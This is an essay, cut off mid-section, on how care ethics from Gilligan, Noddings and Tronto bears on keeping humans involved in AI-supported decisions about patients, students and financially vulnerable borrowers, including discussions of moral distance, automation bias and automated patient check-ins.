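# Care ethics as a reason to keep humans involved in AI-supported decisions about patients, students and financially vulnerable people

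## What care ethics is and how AI enters decisions about people

Care ethics is a moral theory that centres on relationships, dependence and response to the needs of particular people. The psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings developed it in the United States in the early 1980s, and the political theorist Joan Tronto later extended it from families and classrooms to institutions. A care ethicist asks how well someone noticed what another person needed, took responsibility for it and responded. A follower of Kant, by contrast, asks whether an act fits a principle that everyone could adopt, and a utilitarian asks how much welfare it produces. Philosophers, nurses, education researchers and consumer scholars have used care ethics to argue that people should stay involved when hospitals, universities and lenders use AI to help make decisions about individuals.

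### Gilligan's quarrel with Kohlberg

Gilligan had worked as a research assistant to Lawrence Kohlberg, a Harvard psychologist who studied how moral reasoning develops. Kohlberg gave people moral dilemmas and used the reasons they gave to place them at one of six stages. The stages rise from self-interest through loyalty to other people, then loyalty to the law, to universal principles. He had built the scale on interviews with only boys, 84 of them over 20 years, according to The Attic's *Carol Gilligan and the Book That Listened to Girls*, a popular history. EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan* recounts that in results Kohlberg published in 1969, women typically scored at stage three, which concerns relationships and mutual expectations, while men typically scored at stage four, which concerns maintaining the social system. Since higher stages count as more adequate,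 the scale made women look like less developed moral thinkers.

In her book *In a Different Voice* (1982), Gilligan argued that the fault lay in the scale. Her best-known illustration uses Kohlberg's "Heinz dilemma", in which a man must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* summarises two children's answers. Jake treated it as something like a maths problem, in which the right to life outranks the right to property, so Heinz should steal. Amy thought he should not, because he might go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament. She expected that the druggist would help once somebody explained the situation to him. Kohlberg's scale placed Amy a full stage below Jake. In Gilligan's reading, Jake was answering the question of what is just, while Amy was answering a different one, how to respond to the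 people involved.

The claim about women has not held up well. EBSCO points out that Kohlberg drew no conclusion about the sexes, and that the working men and their wives in his sample had led very different lives, which probably explains the gap. Later research that controlled for education found no gap. Critics also faulted Gilligan's samples, which drew heavily on students at elite colleges and women considering an abortion. Vanessa Siddle Walker and John Snarey noted in 2004 that the dilemma changes if Heinz is Black, because a Black man in the United States faces a higher risk of arrest and a harsh sentence. In any case, Gilligan had written that theme, not gender, distinguishes the "different voice".

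None of this weakens the part of her argument that later writers on AI rely on. A person can reason well about a moral problem by attending to the people in it and how they depend on one another, but a scoring system designed around another kind of reasoning will count that as a failure. Looking back, Gilligan (2018) called the absence of women from the research a "huge error" for a psychologist, since women are half of humanity.

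### Noddings and the response of the cared-for

Noddings was a mathematics teacher and school administrator for many years before she became a philosopher, and her examples tend to come from classrooms. The basic unit of her theory is a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) says the carer begins by listening to learn what the other person is going through. Her energy then turns toward the other person's aims, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. When she responds, she need not grant what the person wants, since she may lack the means or think the wish a bad one, but she has to refuse in a way that keeps communication open. Finally, the cared-for shows that the care has reached him. He doesn't have to say thank you, and may instead ask another question, nod, or go back to his project with more energy.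 If he shows no such response, Noddings holds, there is no caring relation, however hard the carer tried.

In *Two Concepts of Caring* (1999), Noddings describes schools where students complain that nobody cares, while their teachers care deeply and work hard. Without calling the teachers uncaring, she says that care has failed there, perhaps through nobody's fault, and that someone should find out what in the situation prevents it.

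Often the trouble is that the carer confuses assumed needs with expressed needs. Suppose a student tells his teacher that he hates school, and mathematics most of all. Mathematics is an assumed need, built into the curriculum, but he has expressed a need for something else. Noddings would have the teacher set the syllabus aside for a time and build trust. The student may then come back to mathematics, or the two may agree that he should take another path. Noddings calls a teacher who presses on, sure that he will thank her some day, a "virtue carer", someone who is conscientious but works from her own idea of what he needs. Noddings considers the relation between physician and patient, like that between teacher and pupil, unequal by nature. The patient cannot care for the physician in return, but his response still determines whether the relation is one of care.

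### Tronto's phases

Tronto starts from a broad definition of care, since a theory about pairs of people leaves out most of what goes on in a hospital or a bank. In 1990, she and Berenice Fisher defined care as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world, meaning their bodies, themselves and their surroundings, so that they can live the best life possible there. Many critics find this too broad, because almost anything counts. Virginia Held, another leading care theorist, limits her account to the needs of the particular people for whom someone has taken responsibility. Tronto answers the objection in the first chapter of *Caring Democracy* (2013; published in Spanish in 2023 as *Redefiniendo la democracia como resolución de conflictos sobre responsabilidades de cuidado*). She argues that caring practices nest inside one another. Someone who washes hospital sheets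 helps patients recover even though she never meets them, and a definition limited to personal encounters would leave out her work.

Fisher and Tronto divided care into four phases, and Tronto added a fifth in 2013. Each phase has a moral element, a quality people need to do it well.

| Phase | What happens | Moral element |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caring about | Someone notices an unmet need | Attentiveness |
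| Caring for ("taking care of" in Tronto's 1993 book) | Someone accepts responsibility for seeing that need met | Responsibility |
| Care-giving | Someone does the actual work | Competence |
| Care-receiving | Someone checks how the person responded and whether the need remains | Responsiveness |
| Caring with | Citizens arrange care in a way that fits with justice, equality and freedom for all | Solidarity |

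Good intentions cover only some of the phases of care in the table. A nurse who notices a patient's high blood pressure and wants to help must also know how to monitor it. Different people also tend to carry out different phases. Tronto (2016), in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, observes that those who control resources may allocate too little because they take too narrow a view of the work, so hospitals often run short of equipment and caregivers learn to cope. Casalini and Re (2021), in *The Political Dimension of Care*, add that people at different levels of a hierarchy, such as a physician and a nurse, can disagree about what a patient needs.

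Tronto does not assume that care is good. Her definition deliberately allows for cases such as colonial rule, which governments described as care for the people they ruled. In *Creating Caring Institutions* (2010) she names two standing dangers: paternalism, in which carers assume they know better than recipients what the recipients need, and parochialism, in which carers favour those close to them. She also lists warning signs that an institution cares badly, including taking needs as given and excluding recipients from judgements about their own care because they lack expertise. Her remedy is an explicit place inside the institution where staff and recipients can argue about what the needs are.

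Noddings and Tronto define "caring for" and "caring about" differently, which causes much confusion. For Noddings, "caring for" means a direct encounter with another person, and "caring about" means concern at a distance, such as sending five dollars to hunger relief and then moving on to other things. She first dismissed "caring about" as inferior to real care. By 1999 she thought it might be the foundation of justice, though she still valued it for creating the conditions in which people can care for one another directly. For Tronto, "caring about" means noticing a need and "caring for" means accepting responsibility for it, which a manager could do from an office.

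Tronto and Noddings also differ on how care is completed. Tronto wants recipients to judge the care they get if they can. When they can't, as with a patient in a coma, other people may judge it by its results. Noddings requires a response from the person cared for, even if that person is an infant. Staff who follow up a decision by studying outcome data are therefore doing at least some of what responsiveness demands on Tronto's account, but none of it on Noddings's.

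### Does care require empathy?

The philosopher Michael Slote puts empathy at the center of care ethics. He sees care as a motive that consists in an empathic attitude toward other people. Psychologists use "empathy" both for knowing what someone else feels and for feeling something similar oneself, and Slote stresses the second.

Noddings agrees that feeling is part of care but denies that care is only feeling. She writes that people are too quick to say "I know how you feel" and often go wrong by imagining how they themselves would feel in the other person's place. She recommends asking questions and thinking about the answers. Her revised golden rule is to do unto others as they would have done unto them.

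Tronto moves further from Slote by treating care as a practice that people get better at by doing it. Held likewise warns that those who call care a virtue may lose sight of it as work. Diemut Bubeck defines care as meeting, through face-to-face interaction, needs that people cannot meet for themselves. Her definition does not require emotional attachment.

If care consists in fellow feeling, a program that feels nothing cannot care, however accurate it is. If care is a practice, one has to ask which of its phases the program performs, how well, and who has accepted responsibility for the rest. The practice view seems more useful for judging institutions because it gives critics something to inspect. It also makes the case for keeping humans involved depend partly on facts, such as how well the program performs.

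### A patient, a student and a borrower

An AI-supported decision is a decision about a person in which an organisation uses a model's score, prediction or recommendation, whether or not a human makes the final choice. The model may be a simple statistical formula or a large language model.

A hospital might use a model to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The model continually updates its estimate using the pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results in the patient's electronic record. When the estimate passes a threshold, a nurse receives an alert, examines the patient and calls a doctor, who decides whether to order tests and start antibiotics. If the hospital lowers the threshold, staff catch more cases early but also answer more false alarms.

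AI typically enters decisions about students through learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about students to predict or improve how they do. A university combines grades, missed assignments and log-ins to the course website to estimate each student's chance of failing or dropping out. An adviser sees the students with the highest estimated risk and decides whom to contact and whether to suggest tutoring, a lighter load or a different course. Some universities could instead let the software send a standard message without an adviser.

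A person applies for a loan, and the lender's model uses their income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability of default. The lender's system approves low-risk applications, declines high-risk ones and sends the rest to an underwriter, an employee who reads the file and decides.

Some applicants are financially vulnerable, meaning their circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm from a financial decision or product. Mung, McGhee and Scott (2026), in *Consumer Vulnerability in Financial Product Innovation*, take this definition from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, which adds that the danger grows when a firm does not act with appropriate care. They conclude that vulnerability comes from how circumstances such as illness, low income or bereavement interact with a firm's policies, not from the circumstances alone. If two customers lose their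 jobs, the one whose bank adds charges is more vulnerable than the one whose bank postpones payments. The same reasoning applies to a patient who cannot describe her symptoms, or a student who has nobody at home to ask about university.

The three models differ in how closely their predictions relate to the needs of the person concerned. The sepsis model estimates a danger to the patient, and the university's model estimates a bad outcome for the student, though the university has its own reasons to want students to stay. The lender's model estimates a danger to the lender. A borrower who is very likely to repay may still be worse off for the loan if she goes without heating to keep up the payments. So the hospital's model can help staff with attentiveness, while the lender's can predict repayment accurately without helping staff notice what the borrower needs.

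### Where a human can stand

Human involvement means any role a person has in an AI-supported decision, from meeting the person affected to approving, overriding or reviewing the AI's output. People can be involved at three points.

People can act before the model runs. A nurse asks the patient how he feels and records the answer, or a loan officer asks what the money is for. Managers and engineers also act at this stage, when they choose what the model will predict and where to set the threshold. Their choices affect every later case, though they usually don't meet any of the people concerned.

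A decision may also require a person to act on the model's output before it can take effect. This arrangement is called a human in the loop, and it is narrower than human involvement in general. The doctor who decides on antibiotics is in the loop, and so is the underwriter, but only for the middle band of applications. How much that person can influence the decision depends on whether they have discretion, meaning the authority to depart from a rule or a model's recommendation, and the time to use it. An underwriter who may only confirm the score is in the loop but cannot change the decision.

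A person can also review the decision afterwards, on appeal, which is a legal right in some places. A declined applicant can then supply facts that the file lacked. But the reviewer may know her only through her file, at what some authors call a moral distance, a separation that weakens concern for the person affected. An appeal also requires someone who knows about the decision and has the energy to fight it. A student whom no adviser called because her score looked safe receives no decision letter to appeal against. In Tronto's fourth phase, those who give the care have a duty to look again, whether or not anyone complains.

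## The argument from care to human involvement

Put in steps, the argument from care ethics to human involvement runs like this:

1. A good decision about a dependent person needs attention to that person's circumstances, someone who takes responsibility, and a readiness to revise the decision in light of how the person responds.
2. A model cannot supply all of these.
3. A human placed in the process can supply what the model lacks, and will.
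4. So a human should be involved.

Step 1 is a moral claim. It takes attentiveness, responsibility and responsiveness from Tronto's list of moral elements but leaves out competence, the element on which a model is most likely to outperform a person. By Tronto's standard, a nurse has not cared well if she listens kindly but misses a case of sepsis that the software would have caught. Anyone who argues from Tronto therefore has to weigh what a human adds against any accuracy lost by involving one.

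Step 2 is largely factual. Whether a model can attend to someone's circumstances depends on the model, and the answer changes as models improve. Cohn (2020), in *In A Different Code*, thought AI did not yet respond well to individual needs, but expected it to do so better than older software, which sorts people crudely and gives them general advice. Language models can now question people at length about their situation. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that users sometimes perceive such models as more empathic than physicians, although a patient may feel understood by a system that has missed what is wrong.

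Responsibility is harder for a model to supply. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that conscience leads people to spend time on morally weighty decisions, and that AI systems have no conscience. More accurate predictions would not give them one. Someone therefore needs to be answerable for the decision, able to justify it and take the blame if it was wrong, but this does not require a human in the loop. A medical director could answer for a thousand sepsis alerts she never saw. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, worry that when AI influences end-of-life planning or emotional support between peers, nobody can tell whether the patient, the clinician or the designer is accountable. They suggest limiting the AI to advice, giving it a way to pass cases to a human, and stating who has the authority to decide.

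Step 3 is also factual. It claims that a reviewer can supply attention and that she will. She can do so only if she has time, information and discretion, and even then she may not. According to *The Technology of Outrage*, people who run AI systems can avoid guilt by placing the moral burden on the program, so an organisation may give a reviewer an excuse not to use the conscience she was hired for. In the interviews on kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), most participants wanted a human to make the final decision. Some feared a life-and-death choice made without empathy, while others liked the objectivity of AI. Their answers are evidence of what people hope for from human experts, which may differ from what the experts do.

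Step 4 is a moral conclusion, and it needs the further premise that involving a human fills the gap better than the alternatives and is worth the delay and expense. It also leaves open what role the human should have. Someone could talk to the person affected before the model runs, or contact her afterwards to learn how she fared, without having to approve each decision.

### Moral distance before AI

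Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023) make a detailed case for step 2 in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*. They argue that AI increases moral distance and that care ethics can help reduce it. They took the idea of moral distance from older writing about genocide and war.

One source is the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). In a passage that Villegas-Galaviz and Martin quote, Bauman wrote that it is difficult to harm a person we touch, somewhat easier to hurt someone we see only from afar, and "quite easy to be cruel towards a person we neither see nor hear". He also called bureaucracy a moral sleeping pill, because superiors judge an official by how well he carries out his task, and an official who handles only a small part of a long process rarely has to think about where it leads. Bauman drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many participants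 obeyed an instruction to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Hannah Arendt had reached a similar view earlier. According to *Drone Personnel* (2017), both thought that technology and scientific language had distanced Nazi officials and doctors from their victims.

Humans were in the loop in all of these cases. Officials processed the papers, and Milgram's participants pressed the switches. Bauman's account helps explain why distance is dangerous, but it also counts against step 3, because it describes people who could have refused and mostly did not.

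The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh connected moral distance with information technology in *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013). He starts from Aristotle's two conditions for holding someone responsible, which are that nobody forced them to act and that they knew what they were doing. A pilot who fires a missile from a drone thousands of miles away may not meet the second condition, because his victims appear as dots on a screen. Coeckelbergh cites Dave Grossman's *On Killing*, which reports that soldiers find it harder to kill the closer they are to an opponent, and hardest when they can see his face.

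Coeckelbergh then revises this thesis. Drone crews spend most of their time watching, sometimes for days or months, through cameras that can show individual faces. One CIA operator told a journalist that when he dropped bombs from a plane, he had no idea whom he hit. With a drone, he saw men playing with their children and, after the strike, women weeping as others carried out the bodies. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging". *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* explores why operators who are highly morally engaged may suffer moral injury, roughly the harm of having acted against one's conscience. Coeckelbergh relies on press interviews and asks for better evidence, and he concedes that bridging does not generally stop pilots from firing.

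If he is right, physical distance matters less than what the decision-maker sees. An underwriter who looks only at a credit score may be more distant from an applicant across the street than from one abroad whose letter she has read. Someone chose what her screen shows and could change it. But the pilots also show that a person can see the individual affected clearly and still do what the organisation expects.

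### How AI adds to the distance

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin divide moral distance into two kinds. Proximity distance separates people in space, time or culture. Bureaucratic distance comes from hierarchy, complex processes and attachment to principles.

Physical distance grows when software replaces a meeting, because the manager no longer sees the employee, or the lender the applicant. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin cite a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, in which Miles Brundage and colleagues warn that automation lets people remain anonymous and feel less connected to those their actions affect.

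The authors use "temporal distance" to mean that people discount consequences far in the future. The effects of AI developers' choices may appear months or years later, and a model can change in the meantime as it takes in new data. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and began using offensive language within hours. Tay seems to show poor foresight more than weakened concern. A better example might be a lender that tests its model on one year's borrowers and never checks how they were living three years later.

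Cultural distance arises when developers build a system in one society and an organisation uses it in another, where its assumptions may not hold. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin give the example of university admissions software that misreads foreign grades.

Hierarchy works in two ways. Managers press developers to cut costs and put the company's interests first, much as superiors in Bauman's account gave orders to officials. People also treat the AI as an authority and accept its output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Adding a human reviewer may therefore fail to reduce moral distance, because the reviewer may also defer to the AI.

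When many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. AI adds developers and data suppliers to the people involved, and sometimes a model whose logic none of them can follow. A manager who does not understand why the software rejected someone cannot easily spot a mistake or explain the decision to that person.

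Villegas-Galaviz and Martin criticize attachment to principles, which they call principlism, when people follow a rule so faithfully that they stop looking at the case. Christian Huber and Iain Munro, who studied moral distance through the works of Kafka, called this "ethical violence". A model that weighs the same variables in the same way for everyone can have the same effect on a large scale, even when its designers chose those variables to be fair. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin extend the criticism to ethical guidelines for AI, which a company can publish without changing much.

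In their conceptual article, Villegas-Galaviz and Martin give reasons to expect that people will care less about those they affect through AI, but they did not test whether this happens.

### Drivers dismissed by software

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin take their main example, Amazon's treatment of delivery drivers, from 2021 reports by Bloomberg and Business Insider. They describe software that rated drivers and dismissed them by email. The dismissed drivers included an Army veteran who said he had done nothing wrong and a mother in financial trouble during the pandemic. Before she was dismissed, the app had rated her work "great", the second-best rating on a scale of Fantastic, Great, Fair and At Risk. Former Amazon managers told Bloomberg that the largely automated system took too little account of what drivers face each day. According to Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, no human intervened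 in the decision, and drivers got no warning that would have let them appeal before they lost the work.

The paper contrasts the software with a human manager. She may have been a driver herself, so she would understand what the data mean on a particular route, and she would have to talk to the driver before dismissing him. In care ethics terms, she would be more attentive, and the conversation would let her respond to what he told her.

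This imaginary manager is a rather good one. Suppose instead that an employee in a distant office has to confirm two hundred dismissals before lunch. She has never driven a van, has the same ratings the software used, and speaks to nobody. Her involvement leaves the veteran no better off.

The example also combines several failures, since the drivers had no human decision-maker, no warning and no chance to respond before they lost their jobs. It is hard to tell which did the most harm. If Amazon had told drivers about a problem a week ahead and asked for their side, some mistakes might have come to light even with software still doing the rating. This remedy also requires a human, who must read the replies and have the power to act on them, but that person would start by listening to the driver rather than by approving a score.

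### Four remedies

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin draw four ideas from care ethics to reduce moral distance. They insist that these ideas are prompts for reflection. If developers treated them as a checklist, the ideas would become the kind of principles that Villegas-Galaviz and Martin criticise.

- **Interdependent relationships.** People live in networks of others who depend on them, so developers should ask how an algorithm affects those networks. A driver may fall behind because she is nursing a sick child.
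- **Context and circumstances.** Those who develop and deploy AI should make sure that it does not strip out the facts that give a number its meaning, such as the traffic on a route.
- **Vulnerability.** They should check that the data do not exploit people's weaknesses, and that a past misfortune does not count against someone's future.
- **Voice.** They should hear from everyone whom the decision affects, including people far away or not yet born. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin distinguish voice from autonomy: a person can exercise autonomy alone, whereas having a voice requires somebody to listen.

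These remedies do not quite match the problem. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin write that AI worsens moral distance "because there is no human in the loop", yet they address most of their advice to the people who design, develop and deploy AI instead of recommending that a human be put back. For voice, they suggest development teams drawn from several disciplines and cultures. They do not specify what a person who reviews individual decisions should do.

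It helps to ask, for each source of distance, what such a reviewer could achieve and what designers or managers could.

| Source of distance | Someone who reviews individual cases | Designers and managers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Can reduce it by talking to the person, but hardly by reading a file | Can build a conversation into the process |
| Temporal | Can do little, since she decides before the consequences arrive | Can follow people up and retest the model |
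| Cultural | Can reduce it if she knows the person's background | Can test the model in the place where they will use it |
| Hierarchy | Can resist it if she may overrule the model without penalty | Can give her that protection |
| Complex processes | May add one more pair of hands | Can name who answers for what |
| Attachment to principles | Can reduce it if she has discretion | Can change a bad rule, but cannot foresee every case |

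On this view, the theory of moral distance supports better design at least as directly as it supports case-by-case review. The best argument for a reviewer concerns attachment to principles. However many variables developers add, they will not anticipate everyone's situation, and a person with discretion can notice when the rule does not fit. This supports having a reviewer who talks to people and can depart from the model's recommendation, but not one who merely confirms its output.

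Cohn extends the emphasis on design to the system's purpose. He asks whether it matters how fair or transparent an algorithm is if its purpose is to detain migrant children away from their parents more efficiently. He thinks AI would be better used to tell people about government help they may be eligible for. An underwriter at the end of the process can approve or decline a loan, but only the people who chose what the lender's model predicts can make it identify borrowers whom repayment would harm.

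Care ethics gives good reason for human involvement if that includes designers setting the model's aim, consulting the people it will affect and following up with them. The case for a human in the loop is weaker, because it depends on how much that person can see and change.

### Does distance make decisions fairer?

Distance also has advantages, as Villegas-Galaviz and Martin acknowledge. A decision-maker who never meets the applicants is less prone to favouritism and can more easily apply the same standard to everyone. If care means closeness, it may bring back the bias that impartial procedures were meant to remove.

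The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* that emotional empathy, feeling what another person feels, is a poor guide to public decisions. People empathise more readily with those who are attractive or who share their background, and with one person more than with many. *Is empathy overrated?* (Bloom, 2017) compares empathy to a spotlight, which shines only where somebody points it. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in 2012, strangers sent so many toys that the town had to recruit hundreds of volunteers to store them. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year, but Bloom, a white professor and father from Connecticut, admits that he had never thought about them before he looked up the figure.

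Bloom also describes an eight-year-old who becomes very ill from a faulty vaccine. Anyone who watches her suffer will want to stop the vaccination programme. If stopping it would cause a dozen other children to die, empathy does not help us weigh their deaths, because nobody knows who they are. An adviser with time for ten students faces a milder form of the same problem. She may give the student who cries in her office an extra hour that she could have spent on two others who never came.

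Care need not involve feeling another person's pain, which partly answers the objection. Bloom himself describes an older relative with cancer who valued doctors who took the time to listen and understand his situation, but who got the most from those who stayed calm when he was anxious. Tronto could agree with all of this. The objection is a more serious problem for Slote, because he makes empathic feeling the core of care.

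Villegas Galaviz (2022), in *Business Ethics and Ethics of Care in Artificial Intelligence*, also separates care from pity. She borrows Patrick Boleyn-Fitzgerald's definition of compassion as understanding another's suffering, being determined to relieve it, and bearing calmly what one cannot relieve. Bloom similarly recommends caring about others without mirroring their distress. Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, defends empathy itself against Bloom, arguing that it is a virtue and not a fixed trait. On that view people could presumably learn to use it better, but Peterson grants that it sometimes leads them to act unfairly.

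A second reply concerns what care requires of an institution. The nursing scholar John Paley complained that care theorists seem to want equal concern for everyone while giving precedence to those nearest to them. Villegas Galaviz answers with the example of a firm that decides to save money during the pandemic by dismissing the ten employees who bring in the least money. One of them has fallen behind because he has two small children at home. She thinks care ethics should lead the firm to question the policy, not to make the exception for him that a critic might expect. The firm could withhold dividends, or ask employees who can afford it to volunteer for shorter hours.

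This defends care against the charge of favouritism, but the remedy is again to change the rule rather than the decision in an individual case. Individual contact is still useful, because the firm would not know that its policy was penalising parents unless somebody had talked to one. A reviewer who hears such stories should therefore pass them on to whoever writes the policy.

In *Care and Justice in the Global Context*, Held (2004) leaves some room for partiality because she thinks the claims of close relationships may sometimes challenge impartial rules. But she wants justice to operate inside caring relations, as when parents treat their children fairly, and she says that institutions that provide care should respect recipients' rights and avoid paternalism. In law, she gives justice priority. This guidance is reasonably clear for a hospital. It is less clear for a lender, which operates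 under law and in a market but can make decisions that leave a family without a home. Held would like markets to have a smaller place in social life, but a loan officer cannot work out from this how to treat an applicant.

Other care theorists have extended the theory to people at a distance. Noddings (1999) warned that those who care only for their own turn care into "something pathological". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later accepted a stronger obligation to distant people and rejected arbitrary favouritism. Alegría, in the Chilean journal *Revista de Filosofía*, argues that moral obligations arise from relationships and vary with how much people depend on one another, so we have obligations to people both near and far away. On this view, a bank has obligations to a borrower none of its staff has met, because she depends on how it handles her debt.

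These replies are stronger as moral theory than as predictions about behaviour. An adviser has the same professional relationship with each student assigned to her, so care ethics gives her no reason to prefer the one who resembles her. She may prefer that student anyway, and studies of bias in human decisions offer evidence of how often this happens. A model can sometimes help by flagging a quiet student who has stopped handing in work, so that the adviser can call someone who would never have come to her office.

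## Applying the argument to patients

Hospitals now use software to talk to patients as well as to estimate their risks. Programs call people after an operation, sort their symptoms by urgency, remind them to take their medicine and reassure them when they worry. A sepsis alert sends a nurse to the patient, but a program that calls patients at home takes over part of the conversation a nurse would have had with them. Care ethicists writing about medicine therefore ask whether software can do some of the caring, and who is responsible if that care goes badly.

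### A check-in after discharge

Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, describes a patient who has gone home and receives automated check-ins through the hospital's online portal. The check-ins cover pain, fever and whether he is taking his medicine. Depending on his answers, the program sends reassurance, standard advice or a prompt to seek help. Wagner grants that it may catch warning signs. But it works from scripted thresholds, and no professional is there to interpret an ambiguous answer, notice what the patient leaves out or take responsibility for how the hospital treats him.

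Wagner bases his definition of care on Tronto's and gives it three elements. Carers respond to the patient's needs as they arise over time. They attend to the patient as a particular person, not merely as a case. Somebody is answerable for how the carers interpreted, ranked and met those needs. Wagner takes technical competence for granted and asks what else good care requires.

Suppose the patient types that the pain is "not too bad, considering". His answer falls below the threshold, so the program replies that he is recovering normally. A nurse who remembered that he never complained on the ward might ask what he meant, but a current language model with access to his notes might produce the same question. Wagner's scripted program is therefore a fairly weak test of the argument, since better software could supply more of the responsiveness and some of the attention to the particular person.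 It would not supply answerability. If the program fails to detect an infection and the patient dies, his family will want somebody to explain what happened, and making the program more fluent does not provide that person.

### When assistance becomes something else

Wagner's conclusion depends on what the software does. In AI-assisted care, it supports clinicians, who remain responsible for interpreting patients' situations and talking to them. In AI-mediated care, it structures or filters the contact between clinicians and patients. In AI-substitutive care, it replaces some of that contact. Wagner accepts that AI-assisted care can be ethically defensible and clinically valuable. He objects mainly to substitution and, to a lesser extent, to mediation. He does not address software that reads scans or handles administration.

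Wagner's example of mediation is a patient who describes his symptoms to a chatbot before he sees a doctor. The chatbot produces a risk score, a ranked list of likely conditions and an urgency category. The doctor is short of time, so she starts from this summary and confirms the items on it instead of asking the patient to tell his story. She may never learn why he put off seeking help or how he is coping at home. Wagner argues that her attention has moved from making sense of the patient's situation to checking the program's account of it, though he does not claim that her diagnosis will be worse. He also cites Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who argue that doctors may follow an AI to protect themselves from legal liability, whether or not they trust it.

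This doctor is a human in the loop, and she formally makes every decision. The same chatbot might merely assist a colleague who had half an hour for each patient. So a hospital cannot tell from the product's label which kind of care it is providing, and would have to observe some consultations to find out.

Wagner also fears that once hospitals treat an automated check-in as good enough, patients and staff may come to think of care as following the right procedure and expect less of one another. This is plausible, but he presents it as a risk and does not show that it has happened. Patients whom nobody used to ring might come to expect more because of the check-in.

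### Can a machine care?

Wagner's case rests partly on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a person who truly cares about something cannot remain indifferent to it. Wagner argues that software has no first-person experience, so it can imitate concern but cannot have any. He also cites Carlos Montemayor and colleagues, who compare a machine that reads emotions without sharing them to a psychopath. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) similarly argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that only humans can be moral agents, because AI lacks autonomy and sentience, and they oppose fully automated medicine.

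Others doubt that inner states should decide the matter. Coeckelbergh argues that in practice people treat others as moral agents because of how they appear and behave, since nobody can observe anyone else's inner states. A 2021 review, *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care*, reports that some researchers go further and see robots not as "faded copies of humans" but as a valuable resource, in many ways superior to people.

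A hospital manager cannot resolve this dispute, and may not need to. Kimani (2026), in *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, proposes asking who, if anyone, has assumed responsibility for a patient's needs, which a manager can check on the rota. The case for human involvement is therefore stronger if it rests on answerability than on a machine's lack of feeling. It still relies on some philosophy, because being answerable takes a certain kind of agent, and a program that can print a justification cannot feel ashamed or lose its licence.

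### Comfort without responsibility

During the pandemic, staff in some intensive care units filled latex gloves with warm water and placed them in the hands of isolated patients. Wagner cites a study in which patients' oxygen levels rose and their blood pressure fell after they received this "love glove". The glove seems to have helped even though nobody was holding the patients' hands, but the researchers did not compare it with a human hand.

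Kimani, a nursing scholar, thinks conversational AI can do something similar on a large scale. In what she calls engineered care, organisations use a system to make people feel cared for, although the system cannot take on the responsibilities of caring. She calls the resulting feeling engineered comfort. Kimani does not dismiss this comfort as fake, and she cites a randomised trial in which surgical patients who consulted ChatGPT reported less anxiety than those who consulted a nurse in the usual way. She worries that because the systems succeed in comforting patients, hospitals will take that comfort as proof that the patients have received care.

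Kimani's main example is a student who is anxious at midnight and opens a mental health chatbot provided by the university. The replies are sympathetic, and the student feels heard and eventually manages to sleep. Kimani compares this with Tronto's account of care. The chatbot detects the distress, its reply brings relief, and the student's calmer state looks like evidence that the need has gone. But nobody has judged how serious the distress is or whether it is getting worse, and nobody has taken responsibility for getting the student help. If the student came back every night for a month, the university might still record the student as very satisfied with the service.

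Kimani argues that a caring relationship is part of the good, not just a way to produce relief, because being cared for means that someone has recognised your need and accepted some responsibility for it. Readers who think only the relief matters still have a practical reason for concern. Reassurance helps a man with a healing wound, but a man with sepsis may die if it keeps him from seeking treatment.

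Kimani does not want to ban these systems. She draws on Zhan's case study of a Chinese migrant woman who turned to AI in emotional distress. Zhan calls the AI's listening a "care-patch", which is valuable when human listening is scarce or comes too late, or when asking for it feels like burdening others. Kimani accepts this use of AI, but objects when an institution treats it as having fixed the lack of human care.

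She also asks what happens to nurses. The company Hippocratic AI sells a system that conducts nursing calls, including check-ins after discharge. The arrangement sounds like AI-assisted care: a nurse chooses the patient, starts the call and reviews the result. The company describes this as "the AI is the tool; the nurse is the clinician". The review helps the patient only if the nurse has time to read the result, knows enough about him and can get him seen. The developers also describe software that selects which details from earlier calls to keep and bring up again, so it influences what the nurse learns about the patient.

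Kimani expects the system to get the credit for nurses' background work when the calls go well, but the nurse is the nearest person to blame when they go badly. The researcher M. C. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In a scenario by Kropf that Kimani discusses, a care robot gives a patient a fatal dose after a nurse writes down her concern by hand but does not update the electronic record. Attention then turns to her duty to keep the robot's information up to date, and away from the people who designed a robot with no other way to get that information.

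### Oversight without authority

In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Mussie (2026) examines a related problem in African health systems where AI advises staff on diagnosis, treatment and referral. Mussie calls it relational displacement. A practitioner still formally oversees each decision, but authority, responsibility and the standard of good judgement shift from the people who know the patient towards the AI system.

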